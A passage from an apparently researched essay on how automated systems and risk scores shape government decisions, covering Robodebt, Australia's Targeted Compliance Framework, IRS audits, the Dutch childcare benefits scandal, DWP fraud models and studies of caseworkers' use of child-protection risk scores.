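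This change fits the definition of value drift because ministers openly approved a plan to recover overpayments, but nobody with authority openly decided that an average would be enough to prove one. It differs from Colorado's in that officials concealed it. Such concealment may be unusual. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), wrong rules got into American benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention.

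The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm Robodebt caused. How much the software contributed is still open to question, since a clerk could have averaged someone's income by hand. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's passage on the human element at the start of an investigation into another Australian benefits system, where the software had not been updated to match a change in the law.

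### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Unemployed Australians on benefit have to meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who don't. Failures earn demerits, and someone with enough demerits enters a "penalty zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation. The person then loses at least four weeks' payment and has to apply again.

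Until 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if they found that a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may" in the rule, and officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

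Officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. As soon as they recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the head of the employment department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024.

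Parliament had changed the formal rules in favour of leniency, but the agencies went on treating people as they always had. This was not value drift, because the institution's values in use had stayed the same. The software was only partly responsible, since the agencies had not changed their procedures either and the officials did not consider the new question. But an official who had read the amended Act and wanted to spare someone would have found no step in the process for doing so.

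The employment department believed that the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice, and the explanatory memorandum to Parliament stated that practice would not change. This partly excuses the department. But the Ombudsman answered that Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever the department had intended.

The misunderstanding persisted because each team relied on another. The department's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording implied, and later said the wording was never designed to support automated decisions. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met within days. Afterwards, the department wrote that it understood there were no effects on Services Australia,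 which raised no further concerns.

Both agencies had quality checks but took the automated step for granted. The department's reviews and training mostly covered whether officials made sound decisions, for example about a person's excuse. Its software tests compared the program with the department's "business rules", the working instructions derived from policy, and the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had compared the program with the Act. Nobody had updated the instructions, so a program that followed them would pass even if it conflicted with the Act. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that had no basis in legislation, but the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations had one. A special team investigated cases where customers had come to serious harm, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual process showed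 none.

Outside lawyers discovered the error in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations almost four months later. In the Ombudsman's view, the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers instead of bearing it. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning at least some people that they could lose their payment.

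The department's compensation scheme gives a rough idea of how much the missing discretion mattered. The department decided to compensate only people whose payments it would not have cancelled if an official had applied the law properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the 964 people, at an average of about A$1,440. This suggests most of the 964 would have kept their payments. However, the reviewers already knew the department was at fault, so they may have been more generous than an official would have been at the time.

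First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments unlawfully, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service. They may already have been over-represented in the penalty zone because of earlier decisions, including those of the private providers who record demerits, so these figures don't show that the lack of discretion itself affected them disproportionately.

### Unlawful coding and lawful coding

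When software contradicts a statute, a court can compare the two. In 2006 a federal court ordered New York City to fix its food stamp system, and Florida settled a lawsuit by agreeing to let relatives apply for children. Such corrections help other claimants only if they change the code, not just the result for the person who complained. Someone also has to notice the problem first. Citron thought that Colorado's invalid rules might have gone unnoticed if the system had failed less spectacularly.

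A court can do much less about coding choices that the law permits. Citron reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate, so the need to automate affected the agency's values before anyone wrote any code. An agency may lawfully prefer a simple policy, and a claimant can hardly sue over a subtler policy that the agency never adopted.

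Australia's cancellation rule is about to move from unlawful coding to this greyer area. Welfare groups objected when the department announced the return of two related powers in October 2026. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) complained that the department had not shown how it would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. The penalties for persistent failures are still on hold. In August 2026 the head of the department, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected them to resume in early 2027, with a person involved in key parts of the decision.

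The Act lets an official cancel a payment but doesn't specify how to decide. One version of the new screen might prompt officials for a reason whenever they cancel, and another whenever they don't. Both leave the official free to decide either way, so both could well be lawful. The second would probably lead to more cancellations, because being lenient and letting a payment continue would take more work.

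## How do risk scores decide whom an agency pursues?

A statute usually defines what makes a claim wrong but leaves the agency to choose which claims to check. No agency can check every claim, so some people spend a week looking for old bank statements to support theirs, while others are never contacted. Officials used to choose cases based on tip-offs, hunches and simple rules, but many agencies now rank them by risk score instead.

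### From past cases to a ranked list

To build a score, analysts collect past cases whose outcome the agency knows, such as claims that investigators found to be right or wrong. They choose an outcome to predict, known as the target, and a set of facts to predict it from. A program then finds the weights on those facts that best separate the wrong claims from the right ones, and uses them to score each new claim. The agency either checks the highest-scoring claims first until its staff run out of time, or checks every claim that scores above a threshold.

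Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong. The same model might give these results at two different thresholds:

| Threshold | Claims checked | Wrong claims found | False positives | Wrong claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold finds 200 more wrong claims and puts 1,300 more honest people through a check. Whether that is worthwhile is a value judgment that depends on how unpleasant the check is and how much harm a missed case does, so a child protection agency may accept far more false alarms than a tax office would. A better model would improve both rows of the table, but someone would still have to pick one. The staffing budget often determines that choice. If an agency doubles its team of investigators, it can lower the threshold without anyone discussing how many honest people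 it is willing to bother.

Past cases can also mislead, because an agency knows the outcome only for people it has checked. If investigators have always checked cleaners and ignored dentists, their records will contain many dishonest cleaners and no dishonest dentists. A model trained on those records will give cleaners higher risk scores, so investigators will keep checking them. The usual remedy is to check some cases at random.

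### Choosing what to predict

The outcome a risk score predicts matters as much as the cutoff for acting on it. Suppose a tax agency can conduct 1,000 audits and has two types of taxpayer to choose from. Type A taxpayers have a 60% chance of an error, and their errors average $1,500. Type B taxpayers have a 30% chance of an error, and their errors average $10,000.

| Target | Type audited | Errors found | Money found | Taxpayers audited without an error |
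|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | A | 600 | $0.9 million | 400 |
| Expected money | B | 300 | $3 million | 700 |

An agency that predicts the chance of an error will be right more often and bother fewer honest people, while one that predicts the expected money from each audit will collect over three times as much. The second agency's audits may also cost more, but they would have to cost $2,100 more apiece to cancel out the extra money it collects.

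Both types of error break the same tax law, and the agency could switch from one target to the other without amending that law. If type A taxpayers are mostly poor and type B taxpayers mostly own businesses, the switch would also change which group the agency treats as suspects. The only record of this decision might be a line in a technical specification.

### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar choice among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays it even to people who owe no tax. Some claimants get it wrongly by listing a child who does not qualify, and others by hiding business income.

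Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. They wanted to know whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule:

P(Black | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black)

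About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. If the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood are each twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds rise eightfold to 96 to 88, a probability of about 52%. The method assumes that the three clues are independent once race is known, which is probably untrue. But the estimates were reasonably accurate when checked against North Carolina voter records, which gave the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers.

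Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method, which weighted each taxpayer by their estimated probability of being Black, understates the gap because Black taxpayers were audited more than others with the same estimated probability. The second, which fitted a straight line to audit rates against that probability, overstates the gap because names and neighbourhoods are linked to audits for reasons besides race, such as income. The true gap should lie between the two results, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The overall audit rate was 0.54%, so they estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

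Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants heavily, but that explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Black claimants did not owe more, either. When the researchers sorted claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every group.

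The choice of what to target explains much of the disparity. The IRS has said publicly that its main program for selecting these audits looks for overclaimed refundable credits. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate selection under different targets. The simulation picked Black claimants at a higher rate than others when it targeted overclaimed credits, but at a lower rate when it targeted all underreported tax.

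The people who underreported the most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Only part of what they owed came from overclaimed credits, so a model built to find overclaimed credits ranked them too low. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on which children qualify, and that kind of error shows up entirely in the credits.

Targeting all underreported tax would find more money, but each audit would cost more. The IRS did 94% of its 2014 audits of these claimants by post, which is cheap. It generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time, and in about two-thirds of cases it holds back the refund until the audit ends. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* notes that the IRS has routinely complained that it lacks the resources to pursue more complex returns. The choice of target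 may therefore reflect a tight budget as much as a view about who deserves scrutiny.

This is only partly a case of value drift. The heavy auditing of claimants dates to a 1997 bargain in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. But the bargain did not specify which errors to look for, and there is no sign that anyone chose the racial pattern that followed. The simulations can't exactly reproduce the IRS's confidential model. The real gap was wider than differences in overclaimed credits would imply, and the researchers suspect that the available data, such as proxies for child custody, predict errors less well for some groups than for others.

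In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged the disparity to the Senate. He announced a substantial cut in mail audits of the credit and work on how the agency selects them. Fewer audits mean less harm overall, but the racial gap among those still audited depends on the target and the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A risk score also played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but most of the harm came from what happened after someone had been selected. The benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority covers part of working parents' childcare costs, paying in advance based on estimates and settling the account later. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs defrauding the benefits system, politicians demanded a tougher approach.

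The Dutch tax authority used a model that scored childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign residents could be fully entitled to the benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

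The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €9,000 and fallen €200 short on their own contribution might have to repay all €9,000. The authority would have demanded the same amount from a parent it had picked at random, so the score did not decide how much a parent had to repay.

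Officials also chose many families without relying on individual scores. Special teams investigated childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and stopped payments to parents for using those agencies. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families. Parents who officials decided had acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan, which made large debts ruinous.

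The courts could have stopped the all-or-nothing practice much earlier. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld it for years before ruling in October 2019 that the law allowed a proportionate approach. Politicians had written a strict law and pressed for its enforcement. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the civil service and the courts in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

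The model made the authority more likely to scrutinize foreign parents, which was a serious wrong in itself. But if the authority had removed nationality from the model and changed nothing else, it would still have ruined families over small gaps in their paperwork. A biased score would have done far less damage if the penalty had been to repay the missing €200.

### Advances of Universal Credit

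Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score the fraud risk of requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance covers applicants' costs until their first payment arrives. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that if a request scores above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and a caseworker reviews it. The caseworker sees no score and does not know whether the model made the referral. A person makes every decision, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency once let software accuse people of fraud.

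DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, sets out the case for targeting. The department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It did not think it could ignore fraud, but asking everyone for evidence would have delayed many honest people who needed money quickly. Requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in a random sample. People whose requests were flagged and then approved waited a median of one extra day.

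Risk scores can spare honest people a check, which is a strong argument for using them. If 5% of requests are fraudulent, DWP would have to review 2,000 at random to find 100 fraudulent ones, and the other 1,900 would be honest. With a model 2.9 times as accurate as random checks, it would need to review only about 690, of which 590 would be honest, so about 1,300 fewer honest people would be checked.

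However, 85% of the people checked in this example are still honest, even though the model is nearly three times as good as chance. The benefit to honest people also depends on DWP using the model to do fewer checks. It could instead do the same number of checks and catch more fraud, which would be reasonable but wouldn't spare anyone a check.

The remaining checks also affect some groups more than others. DWP compared how often the model referred people in different groups, and how often a caseworker then refused them the advance. A ratio of 1 means a group fared the same as its comparison group.

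| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the hardest to defend, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44 and was right much less often. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as referrals of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals so much more often that their legitimate requests were more than twice as likely to be held up. DWP accepted that both patterns needed attention and said it would retrain the model.

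DWP classed the result for couples as "good" because both ratios were below 1, which seems too generous. Couples were referred only 17% less often than single claimants, yet multiplying the two ratios shows that the model found about 80% fewer refusable requests among them. DWP says it wants referrals to match the level of fraud in each group, but for couples it checked only that both ratios were on the same side of 1.

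When DWP measures the model's success, it counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance. An honest person who is refused because they can't produce the right document therefore counts as a fraudster the model caught. The model is also trained on the outcomes of reviews, so it could learn to flag people who are bad at paperwork. The published ratios don't show how often honest people are refused over missing documents.

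DWP became this open only under pressure. It kept an earlier fairness analysis from February 2024 private, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. Its annual report said the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Both statements can be true, since a disparity can be statistically significant without being large or unjustified, but outsiders had no way to judge.

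Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP briefed the committee privately in June 2025 and published its new assessment the next month. The assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the people referred had answered DWP's optional questions about the other eight.

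The campaign group Foxglove quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters" (*We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*). This is right in a sense, because a score that was the same for every request would be useless. But it doesn't settle how much extra suspicion an honest 60-year-old should have to put up with.

### Reviews of existing claims

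DWP also checks people who are already receiving Universal Credit, through a much larger programme called Targeted Case Review. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson expect it to reach millions of claimants in the coming years (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence an agent asks for, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. When the National Audit Office examined the programme in 2025, DWP was choosing cases by simple rules or at random.

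The agents reviewed 924,000 claims in 2024–25 and found something wrong with 20% of them, so about 740,000 reviews found nothing. DWP's random sample for its official statistics found errors in 24% of claims, so targeting seems to have done worse than chance. DWP replied that the two figures aren't comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger sums. DWP faced the same choice as with the type A and type B taxpayers, and it chose to save more money rather than find more errors. Its main measure of the programme's success is the amount saved.

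In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The models can still lead to investigations indirectly, because the advances model refers people to a caseworker, and an agent who suspects fraud during a case review passes the claim to investigators.

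Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help select claims for these reviews. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions, but researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. If it works well, it could considerably reduce the number of fruitless reviews.

Whom a risk model selects will depend largely on what it is trained to predict. DWP aims to reduce overpayments to 2.8% of benefit spending by 2028–29, but it also pays many people too little. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that claimants missed out on £4.9 billion across all benefits in 2025–26, including £1.2 billion because of officials' mistakes. A case review can correct an underpayment as well as an overpayment. But a model trained to predict savings would put underpaid claimants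 at the bottom of the list, because correcting their claims would cost the department money.

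## Do officials still use their own judgment when a tool advises them?

British caseworkers who review requests for benefit advances never see the risk score that may have prompted the review. In many other agencies, officials see the score and have the legal power to disregard it. The tool's effect on the institution's values then depends on how officials use that power.

Officials might defer to the tool because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Pilots in automated cockpits, for instance, may miss a fault because no warning light came on. If an agency's staff defer, the choices built into the tool become the agency's values in practice, whatever the staff believe.

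Officials might instead resist the tool's advice. People who have seen a tool make mistakes often stop relying on it, even if it is more accurate than they are. If an agency's staff resist, the software will change little and the agency will keep its old values, good and bad.

Officials might also follow the tool's advice when it matches what they already believe and ignore it otherwise, which is known as selective adherence. Suppose a tool flags 20 of every 100 families in each of two neighbourhoods, and an official who distrusts the first neighbourhood investigates 18 of the flagged families there but only 10 in the second. The first neighbourhood has almost twice as many investigations, although the tool flagged both equally. The official can also use a score on file to justify each investigation, so the prejudice is harder to see than it was before the agency had the tool.

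### Experiments on advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether people defer too readily to algorithms, known as automation bias, and whether they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first two, members of the public judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants showed no automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They did this about as much with human advice as with algorithmic advice.

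The third and largest experiment tested civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as people forget it. Alternatively, civil servants might be better than the public at this kind of judgment.

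Dutch police officers showed a form of selective adherence in *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 paper by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen. The researchers gave 124 officers recommendations from a realistic mock policing system, varying whether the advice fitted the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice that fitted their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This tendency gives a police force some protection against a faulty tool, but it also means the force can't expect a fair tool to correct its officers' biases.

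These experiments probably understate how common automation bias is, because they show participants the conflicting evidence. Officials at work have to look for it themselves, often in a hurry, and research has found that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely too much on tools.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Researchers have studied Allegheny County's screening tool more than any other in child protection. The county introduced it in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected neglect or abuse to investigate. A call screener takes down the report, looks up the family's records, makes a recommendation and runs the tool. A supervisor then decides whether to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate some serious allegations, so the tool can affect only the other reports, most of which concern neglect.

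The first version used two models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate. The other predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest of these scores. If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could override this.

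This design contained several value judgments. Showing only the highest score favours investigation, since a family with five children has more chances to get a high score than a family with one. The first version also used records of public benefits, so parents who had asked the state for help left more data for the model to use. The county stopped using those records in November 2018.

The tool also assessed risk over a longer period than the staff did. Screeners mostly wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, and some objected to basing an investigation on what might happen in two years. One pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk that the model predicts. If the staff had simply followed the scores, the agency would have shifted from responding to present danger towards acting on forecasts, with no change in the law.

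A technical fault let researchers test whether staff followed the scores. For over a year, the tool displayed wrong scores for some families, partly because database queries returned zeros for events that had happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice, and could recalculate the correct scores and compare them with those staff had seen.

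The tool changed which reports the agency investigated, though the share it investigated stayed at about 45%. Before the tool existed, the agency investigated 58% of the cases that would have been labelled "mandatory", and afterwards it investigated 71% of such cases.

Staff departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" on the screen, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reasons, because more than half of the investigations into cases with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others.

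Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear tendency to discount them. Human judgment therefore helped children whose risk the tool had understated more than it helped families whose risk the tool had overstated. The researchers mention a study of sentencing in Maryland that found nearly the reverse. When a clerical error made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too low, judges tended to follow it, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Officials may be best at catching the kind of error that their institution treats as most serious.

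The Allegheny fault was also relatively easy to catch, because screeners could still open the original records and find the history that the model had read as zero. If the model had instead given too much weight to something such as a parent's old conviction, screeners could not have found the error by checking the records.

The tool displayed a number without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records. This uncertainty matters for language models because they can supply fluent reasons with any recommendation. Explanations did not increase trust in the Dutch police experiment, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not test advice written by a language model.

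### Overrides and the racial gap

Staff who override a tool may be correcting its bias or adding their own. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the Allegheny staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They found that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points under the policy, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

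The county then sent the researchers better data, and they ran everything again. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these corrected figures:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
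| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the comparison of accuracy changed. The score alone was more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. Accuracy here means predicting later reports and foster care placements, which was not quite what the staff were trying to do.

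The table also shows that the gap hardly changed when the county began using the tool. The staff kept the gap from growing much larger only in comparison with a policy that the county never adopted. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) criticises this comparison because the county never designed the tool to work without people.

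The study compared child-welfare decisions before and after the tool's launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the agency was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. That gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, mainly among the highest-risk families. The racial gap in removals of children from their homes within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Racial gaps also varied less from one screener to another. Two of the study's three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution, but an earlier evaluation by outside researchers had also found a smaller gap in investigations.

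Staff and a risk score can each reduce the other's bias. The score rated Black families as riskier on average, and staff overrode it often enough to offset much of the difference. But before the launch, staff had investigated Black families about 6 percentage points more often than white families with the same score, and the tool roughly halved that gap. Treatment of the highest-scoring children became more even partly because the agency investigated more of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this increase occurred for both races and was slightly larger for white children.

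Judges in Kentucky still overrode risk scores when making bail decisions, and the racial gap in those decisions grew after they began receiving the scores, according to research by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Lenient recommendations therefore helped white defendants more, even if the tool treated the two groups alike.

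Uneven use can also leave a tool with little effect. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, reformers expected risk scores to reduce pretrial detention sharply, but studies found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because judges' compliance varied so much. Officials may also consult a score only as a formality when they must use it but do not find it helpful, an idea for which Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, cite Stevenson and Doleac's work on judges.

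### What caseworkers say about a score

Statistics on decisions can't show what officials were thinking, and officials who recall their reasoning in an interview may get it wrong. Eiermann and colleagues avoided both problems by obtaining recordings of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, shortly after the county introduced a tool similar to Allegheny's. They transcribed 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for an average of 12 minutes each. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score, which they were supposed to look at after their initial discussion and then take into account.

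Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found scores in the middle of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later went into foster care, which would have explained what a 12 meant, but nobody discussed it.

Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with the team's view and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone criticise one. When a score disagreed, the caseworkers looked for faults in the tool, arguing that it gave too much weight to old allegations or left out the current one. These arguments were often good, since the model did not use the current allegation at all. But the same limitation applied to the scores they had accepted, so this was selective adherence even if each decision was sensible.

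The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both times towards intervention. One team was inclined to take no action over possible physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but alerted the colleagues handling that case after seeing a score of 20. Across the reports, the researchers found no significant association between score and decision (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04).

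On this evidence, the tool had barely changed the agency's values. But the recordings were made in one county, early in its use of the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers would study them.

### Effects without obedience

A randomised trial in another Colorado county suggests that a score can matter even when staff don't follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to have a score available or not. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. Having the score did not change the overall share of families that teams investigated, and it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores.

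Yet the children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the index fell more clearly among the worst-affected children.

A possible explanation, based on the teams' notes, is that teams with a score summarising the family's history spent more of their discussion on things the model did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. They investigated more of the children who turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than the score alone would have.

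The timing of the score may explain why this trial found more influence than the Douglas County transcripts did. Teams in Douglas County looked at the score after they had already formed a view, so they had a decision to defend. In the trial, teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. The trial also measured the children's health, whereas the transcripts could show only changes of mind that someone voiced. A team may ask different questions because of a score without ever noticing that the score affected it.

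Other recent studies also find that these tools have small effects or mainly affect cases at the extremes of risk. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, but treated lower-risk cases much as before. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 American counties and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children.

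Child protection staff have mostly kept using their own judgment, and combining it with the tool's advice has often worked better than critics feared. This is good evidence that officials don't simply defer to a tool, but only for officials who had time to discuss a case and could consult information the tool lacked. The Polish employment officers who rarely overrode their system worked under different conditions.

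### The cost of overriding

An hour-long experiment can't capture the pressures that build up when officials use a tool every day, such as the effort of disagreeing with it. Allegheny supervisors must document their reasons for overriding a "mandatory" investigation, but not for accepting one. The tool's designers wanted the written explanations to make people reflect, but staff told researchers that they found them tedious to write and doubted that anyone used them. If such a note took ten minutes, it would nearly double the time a Douglas County team spends on an average report.

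Some evidence suggests that this friction matters. In Allegheny, the tool affected the racial gap mostly among families for whom investigation was the default. In the Colorado trial, which had no such default, high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before. But Northampton's supervisors also responded most to the highest scores, so a high score may influence people without any extra paperwork. Randomly varying the paperwork while keeping the score the same would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

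Fear of blame also affects how officials use the scores. If a supervisor closes a report with a score of 19 and the child later dies, the file will show that the supervisor ignored a warning. If the supervisor orders a needless investigation because of the score, the family suffers, but nothing in the file counts against the supervisor. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to follow high scores and can feel free to ignore low ones. This would make the agency more intrusive over time, even if everyone in it disliked the tool.

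The evidence comes mainly from interviews. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. Staff described monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the "mandatory" label. They did not know what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months, and some admitted to following the score against their own judgment. One screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the tool, but did so while a researcher was watching, even though the score was too low to trigger the label. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score.

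Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction. The investigators who had to visit the families complained to them about pointless cases, and supervisors took the investigators' workload into account. The accounts of thirteen people in one office can't establish how these pressures balance out, but they do show that officials can follow a tool without trusting it, so a low override rate could reflect either agreement or fear.

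### Loss of skill and new staff

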